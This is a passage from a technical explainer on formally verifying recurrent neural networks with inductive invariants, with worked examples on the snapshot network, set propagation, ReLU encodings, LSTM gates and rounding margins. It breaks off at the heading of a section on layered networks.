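# Verifying recurrent neural networks with inductive invariants instead of unrolling

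## What unrolling costs and what an inductive invariant replaces

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, called its hidden state, from each time step to the next. Engineers use these networks to recognize speech, translate text, predict when an engine will wear out, and steer machines that observe only part of their surroundings. Formally verifying a network means proving that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in some range. Testing cannot prove this because the range nearly always contains infinitely many inputs.

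Each output of a recurrent network depends on all the inputs so far, so a direct proof about a hundred time steps has to deal with a hundred linked evaluations of the network. Programs with loops pose the same problem, and one standard solution is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that no single pass through the loop can leave. For a recurrent network, the states are hidden states and each pass through the loop is one time step. If every state in the set is safe, proving that one time step cannot leave the set shows that the network is safe at every time step.

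### The network and the query

The simplest recurrent network, which the literature calls "vanilla", follows two equations:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

oₜ = g(V hₜ + c)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ the hidden state and oₜ the output. Training fixes the matrices W, U and V and the vectors b and c, which are the same at every step. The starting state h₀ is usually a vector of zeros. The matrix W makes the network recurrent. If all its entries were zero, earlier steps would have no influence on later ones.

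The activation functions f and g act on each coordinate separately. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so a solver for linear constraints can treat it exactly, one piece at a time. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. No finite number of straight pieces reproduces it, so most methods enclose it between simpler bounds, a step called relaxation. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Applying a gate multiplies one curved function by another, which makes the bounds harder to find.

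Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, define a verification query by four items: a condition P on the inputs, the network N, a condition Q on the outputs, and a horizon Tmax, the number of steps over which the property must hold. Q describes the bad outcome. A solver searches for inputs that satisfy P and lead to Q, and if none exist (the query is "unsatisfiable"), the property holds.

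Their toy example has one hidden unit, hₜ = max(0, hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), which is also the output. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If every input lies between −3 and 3, the output cannot reach 16 within a horizon of five steps, because each step adds at most 3 and five steps add at most 15. It can reach 16 within a horizon of six.

Most published queries concern robustness, meaning whether an adversary can change the network's classification of a correctly classified sequence by altering each number in it by at most some small ε. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites small-noise attacks with a 100% success rate against DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text engine. A robustness proof covers only one sequence and its neighbours, so researchers report the share of a sample of sequences for which the proof succeeds.

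When the network controls a machine, the property to verify is usually about the machine, for instance that a pole stays upright. A proof must then track both the network's hidden state and the machine's physical state.

### Unrolling

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) offered the first general method for verifying recurrent networks and built it into a tool called RNSVerify. The method removes the loop by making one copy of the network for each time step. The first copy receives h₀ and x₁ and passes its hidden state to the second copy, which also receives x₂, and so on up to the horizon. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network that takes the whole input sequence at once. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it computes exactly the same output as the original on every sequence of that length, so any verification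 tool for feed-forward networks can be used on it.

RNSVerify uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy a set of linear constraints while some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU records which of its two linear pieces applies. For ReLU networks and linear properties, the method is sound (it never declares a false property proved) and, up to the chosen horizon, complete (it always reaches a definite answer). If the property fails within that horizon, the method returns a run that violates it. In one pendulum test, this was a three-step run in which the controller kept pushing the same way and the pendulum tipped 0.046 radians to the left, just past the permitted π/70.

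Jacoby and colleagues calculate that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps produces a feed-forward network with (t − 1)·n new nodes. The network grows only linearly with t, but verifying a feed-forward network is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative leaves two cases to examine, so m such units leave up to 2ᵐ combinations. Good solvers discard most of them early, but are not guaranteed to. A network with 64 recurrent units has at most 2⁶⁴ combinations in one step and 2⁶⁴⁰ in ten.

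For a controller, the problem grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. The agent chooses an action at every step, so at step n RNSVerify adds a new unrolling of length n and encodes the early steps again. In the pendulum test, with a network of 16 hidden units, the problem had 273 variables at one step. At eight steps it had 11,130 variables when the unrolled network multiplied all inputs by their weights at the start and passed the results along, but 4,970 when it passed the raw inputs along and weighted each one at the step that used it. On one eight-step query, the second method cut the solver's time from 693 seconds to 0.7.

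In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) give the clearest measurement of how long verification by unrolling takes. They trained a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 units for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which an agent fires small engines to land a craft between two flags in unpredictable wind. They then checked whether the craft's tilt stays below a given angle at step t, for three different angles. The table gives the range of times across those angles, in seconds, with a limit of 10,000.

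| Step t | RNSVerify (unrolling) | Recursive integer programming | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 4 | 1,725–1,829 | 49–60 | 33–39 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

From step 3 on, each additional step made RNSVerify take roughly four to five times as long, and at step 6 it timed out on all three angles.

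The recursive encoding, which Hosseini and Lomuscio had published two years earlier, describes the hidden state at step t with constraints that refer to the variables of step t − 1. It therefore encodes each step once, without building an unrolled network, which probably explains much of its advantage. But each step still adds variables to the problem, and the solver still has to consider them together.

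The combined method starts by computing interval bounds on every quantity, which takes little compute. Where these bounds show that the input to a ReLU cannot change sign, the encoding doesn't need a 0-or-1 variable for it, and the solver has one fewer case to consider. Hosseini and colleagues report a gain of around an order of magnitude over the plain recursive encoding for the longer horizons, but their figures at step 10 show a smaller, though still useful, factor of 3.5 to 4. The combined method's running time also still rose eight- to elevenfold between step 5 and step 10. Real applications can run to hundreds of steps, so better encodings of this kind raise the number of steps that can be verified but don't remove the limit.

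### Propagating sets step by step

Another way to avoid unrolling the network is often mistaken for using an invariant. Instead of asking a solver about all steps together, one computes the set of hidden states possible after one step, uses that set to compute the states possible after two, and continues to the horizon. This requires only one copy of the network, applied at each step to a set of hidden states rather than a single vector.

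*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) does this with star sets. A star set has a centre c, direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It consists of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy the constraints, and any bounded convex polyhedron can be described this way. Star sets suit recurrent networks because the linear part of a step takes almost no computation. Multiplying the set by W only requires multiplying its centre and directions by W. Adding a new input set requires adding the two centres and combining the lists of directions and constraints, and the result contains every sum of a point from each set.

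The ReLU is the computationally demanding step. The algorithm applies it to one hidden unit at a time. If a coordinate is positive throughout the star, nothing changes, and if it is negative throughout, it becomes zero. If it takes both signs, the algorithm splits the star where the coordinate is zero and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative part. With n units, one star can become 2ⁿ stars in a single step. Each of those can split again in the next step, giving up to 2ᵀⁿ sets of hidden states after T steps. The exponential growth that unrolling leaves to a solver therefore appears here in the number of polyhedra.

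That is a worst case, and actual growth varies widely. Tran and colleagues ran the exact method on a small speaker-recognition network with one hidden layer and 25 input sequences. Ten of the sequences still had a single output set after 20 steps. The worst sequence had 3 sets after 5 steps, 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, which is growth by a factor of about 1.6 a step, and the time rose from 0.05 seconds to 378. On average, the method was still about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) nonetheless describes methods that compute exact reachable sets, the sets of all states a network can be in, as confined to small networks.

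Tran and colleagues offer a variant that avoids the splitting by giving up exactness. It encloses the two pieces of each undecided ReLU in a triangle, so each star produces only one new star. The new star is an over-approximation that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. The property holds if this star misses the bad region. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the overlap may contain only unreachable states.

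Even this method slows down as the number of steps grows, because each step adds variables and constraints to the star. On a network with two hidden layers of four memory units each, the average time rose from 0.07 seconds at 5 steps to 509 seconds at 20, and the number of sequences proved robust fell from 25 of 25 to 21. A coarser setting, which estimates each neuron's range instead of calculating it exactly, took 0.43 seconds at 20 steps but proved only 12 sequences robust.

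Exact splitting is not available for tanh or gated networks, so linear bounds take its place. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) encloses each activation between two straight lines that are valid over the range its input can take. To get an upper bound on an output, the method starts at the last step and replaces each hidden unit with its upper line where the weight on it is positive and its lower line where the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the last input and the previous hidden state. Repeating the substitution for each earlier step leaves a linear expression in the inputs alone. Its maximum over a small ball of perturbed inputs has a closed formula, which gives a certified bound. The method covers vanilla networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

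The products in an LSTM have to be bounded by planes instead of lines. Ko and colleagues find these planes by running a numerical optimisation for every operation, which Ryou and colleagues found too slow for speech classifiers. Their verifier, Prover, samples points on the curved surface and uses linear programming to compute the best plane under them. It then lowers the plane by the largest amount it rises above the surface, so that it stays below the surface everywhere.

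The tightest plane for each operation need not give the tightest final bound. In a small worked example, a single LSTM cell classifies correctly if one output exceeds the other. Using the tightest plane for each operation proves only that the difference is at least −0.11, which isn't enough to show that the classification is correct. Prover therefore computes several valid planes for each operation and uses gradient descent to find a mixture that raises the final bound. With that mixture, the lower bound is positive, so the classification is proven correct.

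None of this prevents errors from accumulating, because the hidden state at one step is an input to the next, and any slack in its bounds carries over. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) still identify this accumulation as the central difficulty. They address it by splitting the ranges of hidden units at the time steps that matter most to the property.

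A small network from Hosseini and colleagues shows how bad unrolling can get. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The hidden state is a single number z that starts at 0, and each step replaces it with ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z). The property to verify is that z never exceeds 2.

Interval arithmetic puts y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, which gives an upper bound of 1 on y₁ − y₂. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, and the proof fails at step 3. But y₁ never exceeds y₂, because x₁ is not negative, so z stays at 0. The bound on z grows because interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between y₁ and y₂, and the recurrence adds the same error at each step.

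### The three conditions

Propagation up to a horizon, however precise, gives a list of sets, one for each step. It leaves open what happens at the step after the last one. An inductive invariant is a single set for all steps. Write F(S) for the set of hidden states that one step can produce from some state in S under some allowed input. A set I proves the property if three things hold:

1. The start lies in I, that is, h₀ ∈ I.
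2. One step stays in I, that is, F(I) ⊆ I.
3. Every state in I satisfies the property.

The first two conditions make I an inductive invariant, and the third makes it useful. Hosseini and colleagues state the same conditions for a controller. In their version, each member of I pairs a physical state with a hidden state, and there can be several starting states, all of which must lie in I.

The three conditions cover every horizon by ordinary induction. The state h₀ is in I. If hₜ₋₁ is in I, then for any allowed input hₜ is in F(I), which lies inside I. Every state is therefore in I, and by the third condition the property holds at each one. This is true even if the inputs differ from step to step and an adversary chooses them, as long as each one is allowed. The conditions don't depend on the horizon, so checking them takes the same amount of computation for ten steps as for ten million.

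For the network with the state z, the interval from 0 to 2 works as I. It contains the starting value, 0. Because y₁ − y₂ is never positive, a step cannot increase z, and ReLU keeps z from going below 0, so no step leads out of the interval. Every number in the interval is at most 2, so the property holds at every step, whereas interval propagation failed to prove it at step 3.

Checking the inclusion F(I) ⊆ I requires a method that tracks how y₁ and y₂ are related. Plain interval arithmetic would again allow z to rise from 2 to 3 and would reject a valid invariant. But an exact check is now feasible because it involves only one copy of the network, though in the worst case it is still exponential in the size of that copy.

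This network never visits any state in the interval except 0. An invariant always contains every reachable state, by the induction above, but it can also contain many unreachable states as long as they satisfy the property too.

A set can contain every reachable state and still not be an invariant, because a step from one of its unreachable states may end outside the set. The sets produced by set propagation have a different defect. Tran and colleagues call their star sets an "invariant set" over finite time steps, which fairly describes what the sets enclose, but their algorithm doesn't check that a further step would stay inside, so the guarantee covers only those time steps.

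Some invariants are easy to find. In a vanilla tanh network that starts at zero, every coordinate of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the box with those limits meets the first two conditions whatever the weights are. It may not meet the third, because a box that ignores the weights gives very little information about what this particular network does. It is hard to find a set that is large enough to be closed under a step and small enough to exclude every bad state, and no procedure can always find one because the general problem is undecidable.

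For some true properties, no such set exists. In the toy network hₜ = max(0, hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with inputs between −3 and 3, the output stays below 16 for five steps. But a run of 3s eventually pushes the state past any fixed limit, so the smallest invariant that contains 0 is the whole half-line from 0 upwards, which includes 16. A fixed set of hidden states can prove only properties that hold at every step. A property that covers a limited number of steps needs an invariant that depends on the step number. RnnVerify, the tool of Jacoby and colleagues, provides one by letting the bounds on each memory unit change in proportion to the number of steps so far.

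## Checking a proposed invariant with one step of the network

A single substitution shows whether a proposed invariant, a set I, contains the starting state. Checking that no step leaves I and that I rules out every bad outcome requires a verifier, because these checks cover infinitely many states and inputs. Jacoby and colleagues turn both into queries about a feed-forward network with only one more neuron than the recurrent network.

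### The snapshot network

A memory unit in a recurrent network stores a neuron's value from the previous step and feeds it back into the network. Jacoby and colleagues remove this loop by replacing each memory unit with an input neuron connected by the same weights. The resulting snapshot network computes the new state h′ and the output from the previous hidden state h and the current input x. It has no memory, so existing tools for feed-forward networks can analyse it.

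The extra neuron is an input t for the step number. It connects to no other neuron and appears only in constraints, where it allows the invariant's bounds to change with time. The solver treats t as a real number, so it also considers values such as 2.5 that aren't actual steps. The proof is still valid because it covers every actual step. An invariant that is a fixed set I doesn't need t.

The verifier then answers two questions:

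- Induction query: is there a state h in I and an allowed input x for which h′ lies outside I?
- Property query: is there a state h in I and an allowed input x for which the output is bad?

If the induction query is unsatisfiable, no step leads out of I, so I is an inductive invariant as long as it contains the initial state. If the property query is also unsatisfiable, no bad output can occur at any step. The property query alone doesn't prove this, because a set that isn't an invariant may leave out states that the network reaches.

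When I is a box over n hidden units, a state is outside I if at least one of 2n bounds fails. One can check for this with a single query that joins the 2n possible violations with "or", or with 2n smaller queries. Each smaller query tests whether the new state can violate one particular bound, given that the old state satisfies all 2n.

### A neuron that halves its state

Take a network with one hidden unit that starts at 0 and follows

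h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), with x between −3 and 3.

Let I be the interval from 0 to 6. The largest possible new state is 3 + 3 = 6, which comes from h = 6 and x = 3, and ReLU prevents the new state from being negative. The induction query is therefore unsatisfiable, and h stays between 0 and 6 for any number of steps.

The interval from 0 to 5 fails the check. A solver can return h = 5 and x = 3, which give h′ = 5.5. The state h = 5 is a counterexample to induction, meaning a state inside the proposed set from which one step leads outside it. In this case the network can reach that state. Inputs of 3, 3 and 2.75 take h from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5, and another input of 3 takes it to 5.5. Because h can exceed 5, no invariant can prove that it never does.

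The interval from 0 to c passes exactly when 0.5c + 3 ≤ c, that is, when c is at least 6. Repeated inputs of 3 produce the values 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, which approach 6 without reaching it, so any closed interval with a smaller upper bound would leave some of them out.

Larger intervals also pass, and they can prove a bound tighter than their own upper end. From the interval 0 to 10, one step leads to at most 8. If the output is the new state h′, the property query then proves that the output never exceeds 8, even though the interval contains 9. This invariant would fail the condition that every state in I must be safe. The query of Jacoby and colleagues is slightly less strict because it applies to the output after one more step.

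### A true statement that fails the check

We now add a second unit, g′ = ReLU(h), which also starts at 0. Since h is never negative, g holds the value that h had one step earlier, so g never exceeds 6.

Suppose the proposed invariant is "g is at most 6". The snapshot network has two state inputs, h and g, but the invariant limits only g. A solver can choose h = 7 and g = 0, which gives g′ = 7, so the induction query is satisfiable and the check fails.

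But the network never reaches h = 7. The statement about g is true, and the check fails only because the proposed set leaves out a fact about h that the statement depends on. Adding "h is at most 6" fixes this. From any state with h ≤ 6 and g ≤ 6, the new h is at most 6 as before, and the new g is at most 6 because the old h was. The pair of bounds is inductive, although the bound on g alone isn't. A stronger claim can be easier to prove by induction because the inductive step can assume more.

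For both failed attempts, "h is at most 5" and "g is at most 6", the solver returns "satisfiable" with a state and an input, so the result does not distinguish the two cases. Only a run from the starting state can show that a violation is real, and simulation or unrolling a few steps may find one. If no run is found within, say, ten steps, one might still exist at the eleventh, so it often makes sense to repair the invariant next. A satisfiable property query is ambiguous in the same way, since the bad output may come from a hidden state that the network cannot have at that step.

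### What one step costs with ReLU units

In practice, verifying a property over a longer horizon takes little extra time. On one small speaker-recognition network, RnnVerify settled a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool RNSVerify reached a 24-hour time limit. How hard the single step is to check depends on its structure.

The check is easy when the step consists of a single vanilla layer and I is a box. Each new unit is then an increasing function of a weighted sum, so it reaches its largest value when every old unit and input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every one with a negative weight is at the bottom. This calculation is exact, takes almost no time, and works for tanh as well as ReLU.

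The check becomes difficult when several layers lie between the old state and the new one, or when the invariant ties units together, as in h₁ + h₂ ≤ 7. The answer then depends on which ReLUs are active at the same time. The NP-completeness that limits unrolling applies here too. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network maps some point of one polyhedron into another is NP-complete, as *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) recounts. A correct guess of which ReLUs are active leaves only linear constraints, which linear programming can solve quickly.

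Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the original proof. Their version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), identifies the number of ReLU units as the source of the difficulty. The problem stays hard even if all weights and biases come from three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), it also stays hard for a network with one layer and one output. Checking a bound on a weighted sum of new hidden units leads to a query of this form. Narrow layers don't help either, since Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove NP-completeness for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each layer.

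Anyone can confirm a counterexample to induction by running the network once on the state and input that the solver returned. Showing that a set is inductive requires proving that no counterexample exists, and no similarly short certificate is known for that. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) classes checking that none exists as coNP-complete.

In a mixed-integer program, four inequalities tie each ReLU to its 0-or-1 variable, here called δ. Let y = ReLU(z), and suppose z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The inequalities are:

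- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. If δ is 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0. So the two values of δ reproduce the two pieces of the ReLU exactly.

For the halving neuron with h between 0 and 5, z = 0.5h + x lies between −3 and 5.5. The encoding is y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 5.5δ and y ≤ z + 3(1 − δ). The induction query adds y > 5, and the solver finds h = 5, x = 3, δ = 1 and y = 5.5. With h between 0 and 6, z is at most 6, so the third inequality becomes y ≤ 6δ. This contradicts y > 6, so the solver can stop without trying either value of δ.

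A solver usually begins by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1. The four inequalities then describe the same triangle as in the approximate star-set method, with the line y = u(z − l)/(u − l) as its upper side. If this looser problem has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver tries again with δ fixed at 0 and then at 1 for some units.

The numbers l and u come partly from the invariant I, which supplies the range of each old hidden unit. A tight invariant gives narrower ranges than a loose one, so the solver has fewer cases to examine. Jacoby and colleagues report that RnnVerify spent 85% of its running time on induction queries.

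### Why tanh and sigmoid are different

Splitting into cases does not make a tanh or a sigmoid linear. For networks with several layers of such units, it isn't known whether any algorithm can always give the exact answer.

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all verification queries for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function called NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that this question is equivalent to one the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. An algorithm exists that decides the truth of any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order, and Tarski asked whether one still exists when statements may also use the exponential function.

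The equation y = sigmoid(z) is equivalent to (exp(z) + 1)·y = exp(z), and a similar equation expresses tanh. Every verification query is therefore a statement in Tarski's language, so an algorithm that decides statements in that language would decide the query.

The other direction requires recovering the exponential function from a network's activations. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse of the sigmoid is ln(x) − ln(1 − x), and twice the inverse of tanh is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Subtracting the second from the first gives ln(x) − ln(1 + x), and adding NLReLU(x), which equals ln(1 + x), gives ln(x). Using logarithms, a query can express multiplication by requiring ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(c), and then enough of the exponential function to settle Tarski's question.

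This second argument depends on NLReLU, as Isac and colleagues acknowledge. For networks with only tanh and sigmoid units, they show that solving Tarski's problem would be sufficient, but not that it is necessary. An earlier paper, *Verisig* (2018), similarly concluded that such queries are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials, is true. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units are decidable, so the open question concerns steps with more hidden layers. That question was still open in 2026, when the lecture notes listed the status of Tarski's problem as unknown.

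Allowing a small error removes this obstacle. In the version Bournez and colleagues study, a verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the bad region, and must report none if every output stays more than 2δ away. Between these distances, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other common activations, even with six neurons per layer, so it is about as hard as the exact problem for ReLU.

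The bad region of the induction query is everything outside the proposed invariant I. A tolerant verifier may reject I unless every step from I lands inside it with some margin. For the halving neuron, the interval from 0 to 6 has no margin because one step can land exactly on 6. The interval from 0 to 7 has a margin of 0.5.

Most tools use relaxations to handle smooth activations. The sigmoid curves upwards below zero and downwards above it, so the correct bounding lines depend on the range of the input. Where it curves downwards, the straight line between its endpoints is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) works out these lines region by region for a closely related task, checking functions whose sign defines the set a controlled machine should stay in.

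Over inputs from 0 to 4, the line between the endpoints lies up to 0.14 below the sigmoid. If the verifier splits the range at 2, the largest gap falls to 0.04 on the first half and 0.02 on the second. More splitting shrinks the gaps but never closes them. Lin and Hong note the same contrast in their refinement method, where splitting at zero makes ReLU exact on each side but only tightens the bounds for tanh and sigmoid.

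A failed check may only mean that the relaxation was too loose, but the relaxation error does not accumulate as it does in step-by-step propagation, because the induction query covers only one step. If the enlarged set of new states still fits inside I, the next step starts from I again rather than from the enlarged set.

### Gates multiply two unknowns

In an LSTM, two vectors pass from each step to the next, the cell state c and the vector h that the other layers see. Both belong to the hidden state, so both become inputs of the snapshot network and the invariant has to bound both. The update is

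cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gates fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are sigmoids of weighted sums of hₜ₋₁ and xₜ, and the candidate c̃ₜ is a tanh of another such sum. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) names the products, a sigmoid times a tanh and a sigmoid times a cell value, as the key difficulty in enclosing an LSTM step. GRUs contain products of the same sort.

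A loose bound on the cell state makes the relaxation less precise, which makes that same bound harder to prove. Suppose a gate lies between 0 and 1 and a cell value lies between −4 and 4. When the gate is 0.5 and the cell value is 0, their product is 0, but the tightest planes that are valid over the whole range allow anything from −2 to 2. If the invariant permits cell values between −8 and 8, the tightest planes allow anything from −4 to 4.

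Products also make exact checking harder in theory. Bournez and colleagues cite a proof by Wurm that verifying networks with a nonlinear polynomial activation, such as squaring, is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers generally believe that problem is harder than NP. Jacoby and colleagues restrict their method to vanilla networks and leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

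### What current verifiers accept

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest annual competition, gives a fair picture of the available tools by reproducing each team's description of its own. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. Its developers say it supports recurrent networks and activations including ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. The PyRAT team, which placed third, also lists support for recurrent networks, ReLU and sigmoid. NNV, in fifth, computes star sets for recurrent networks. Other entrants are narrower. Bright and nnenum, for example, handle only ReLU networks.

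The competition did little to test the tools' claims to support recurrent networks, since the report's overview of benchmark networks lists no recurrent ones. This matters less for checking invariants, because the snapshot network of a vanilla ReLU RNN is an ordinary ReLU network, which even tools that support fewer kinds of network may be able to read.

One benchmark, cersyve, comes close to the induction query. Each of its networks combines a machine's dynamics, its controller and a neural safety certificate. The verifier checks whether the certificate excludes unsafe states and whether any step leaves the set that the certificate marks as safe. The machines have only two to six state variables, and the combined networks have at most a few thousand parameters. The 12 instances have a total time limit of about 0.3 hours.

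The query format has also been an obstacle. The induction query compares each output with a constant for a fixed box, but with the input t for bounds that depend on the step number. Some queries of the second type didn't fit the competition's old format, VNN-LIB 1.0. Another benchmark worked around this with extra connections that copied the inputs to the output layer. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports several networks and nonlinear operations in one specification. Every benchmark in the competition's main track now has a version in the new format.

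### Rounding errors

The arguments above treat weights and states as real numbers. Solvers and deployed networks both use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds nearly every result.

Rounding in a solver can cause two kinds of error. Solvers accept small violations of a constraint, so they may report a counterexample that isn't real. In the ReLU encoding, if u is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero, the inequality y ≤ u·δ lets a supposedly inactive unit output up to 10. A false counterexample wastes time but doesn't produce a false proof. Rounding can also make a bound slightly too narrow, which is dangerous because the bound can then exclude a real behaviour and produce a false proof. According to its developers, PyRAT guards against this second error when it runs on a CPU.

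Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect, and they are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult queries. Two of the competition's benchmarks help with this problem. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately placed where standard attacks rarely find them. Such tests have become more important as AI systems have begun to write verifiers. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that placed second.

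In earlier editions of the competition, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another refuted it with a counterexample the rules accepted. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output satisfies its constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. The organisers concede that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

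An invariant that fits exactly always produces such a case. For the interval from 0 to 6, the induction query is whether h′ can be greater than 6. Linear solvers generally accept "at least" but not "greater than", so the query becomes whether h′ can be at least 6. Since h′ can be exactly 6, this query is satisfiable and the check fails. The interval from 0 to 6.1 passes because its largest new state is 6.05, which makes "h′ is at least 6.1" unsatisfiable by a margin of 0.05.

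The same margin also covers rounding error in the deployed network. If rounding changes each new state by at most η, the interval from 0 to c is still inductive when 0.5c + 3 + η ≤ c, or equivalently c ≥ 6 + 2η. With c = 6.1, the proof holds for any rounding error up to 0.05 per step, which is far more than floating-point arithmetic would introduce here. It holds for any number of steps, because the check already allows each step to start anywhere in the interval. A guarantee about the deployed program therefore requires a bound on the rounding error in one step and an invariant with a margin larger than that bound.

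### Inputs that break the assumption

Both queries assume that the current input is allowed, and the induction argument uses this assumption at every step. A single input outside the allowed range can break the guarantee for many steps afterward. If the halving neuron is at 6 and receives a 4 instead of a 3, its state rises to 7. If every later input is 3, which is allowed, the state falls to 6.5, 6.25, 6.125 and so on, but never gets back down to 6.

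The assumption must also take the same form at each step. Jacoby and colleagues call such properties time-agnostic. A condition such as "the second input is at least 10 at step 7" can't be used directly, because a snapshot network has no step 7. They describe ways to relax this restriction, but their benchmarks all satisfy it. Each one repeats a single input vector at every step and lets an adversary change each number in it by up to 0.01.

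Real recordings vary over time, so one way to check robustness around a recording with a single fixed invariant is to use a box that contains the permitted inputs of every step. If one coordinate of the recording moves between −1 and 1, the adversary can then choose any value from −1.01 to 1.01 at each step, even though the original robustness question limited changes to 0.01 from the recorded value. A proof under this wider assumption is still valid, but the check may fail for a network that is robust.

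Limits that apply across steps cause a similar loss. Suppose an adversary may alter at most three inputs in the whole sequence. A query about a single step has no record of earlier alterations, so it has to allow another one every time. Adding a counter to the state, with its own update rule, lets the check cover the original limit, but the invariant must then bound the counter as well.

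## Bounds that grow linearly with time

A solver needs a proposed invariant to check. RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby and colleagues, generates one automatically. It fixes the form of the invariant in advance, so it only has to find two numbers per memory unit.

Let h be the value that a memory unit holds when step t begins. The template is

b·(t − 1) ≤ h ≤ a·(t − 1)

with t − 1 because the network has completed t − 1 steps by then. At t = 1 both bounds are zero, so the template always contains the starting state. The slopes a and b decide whether the other two conditions hold. Jacoby and colleagues chose straight lines because most verification tools accept linear constraints, and once the slopes are fixed numbers, both bounds are linear in h and t.

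### One memory unit

In the toy network h′ = max(0, h + x), with inputs between −3 and 3, the output must stay below 16 for five steps. If h is at most a(t − 1), then h′ is at most a(t − 1) + 3, and the template requires it to be at most a·t. The induction query therefore has no solution when a is at least 3. At step 5, h is at most 4a and the output is at most 4a + 3, which is below 16 when a is less than 3.25. Any slope a with 3 ≤ a < 3.25 therefore completes the proof.

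For a single unit, Jacoby and colleagues find the slope by binary search, starting at the midpoint of the range from −M to M, where M is a large number.

- If the induction query has a solution, the slope is too small, and the search continues in the upper half.
- If only the property query has a solution, the slope is inductive but too loose, and the search continues in the lower half.
- If neither has a solution, the property is proved.

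With M = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.01, this search takes at most 18 rounds. A symmetrical search finds the lower slope. If the algorithm hasn't found a proof by the time the range shrinks below the tolerance, it stops. The property may be false, or it may be true but need an invariant of another form.

Binary search works only if raising the slope far enough makes the bound inductive, which isn't true for every neuron. One counterexample is h′ = max(0, 1.5h + x) with the same inputs. At step 3 the template allows h to be as large as 2a, so h′ can reach 3a + 3. This exceeds the template's limit of 3a for h′, so no slope works. The neuron's state can grow exponentially, and a line that stays above it for a few steps still fails the induction check.

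### One layer after another

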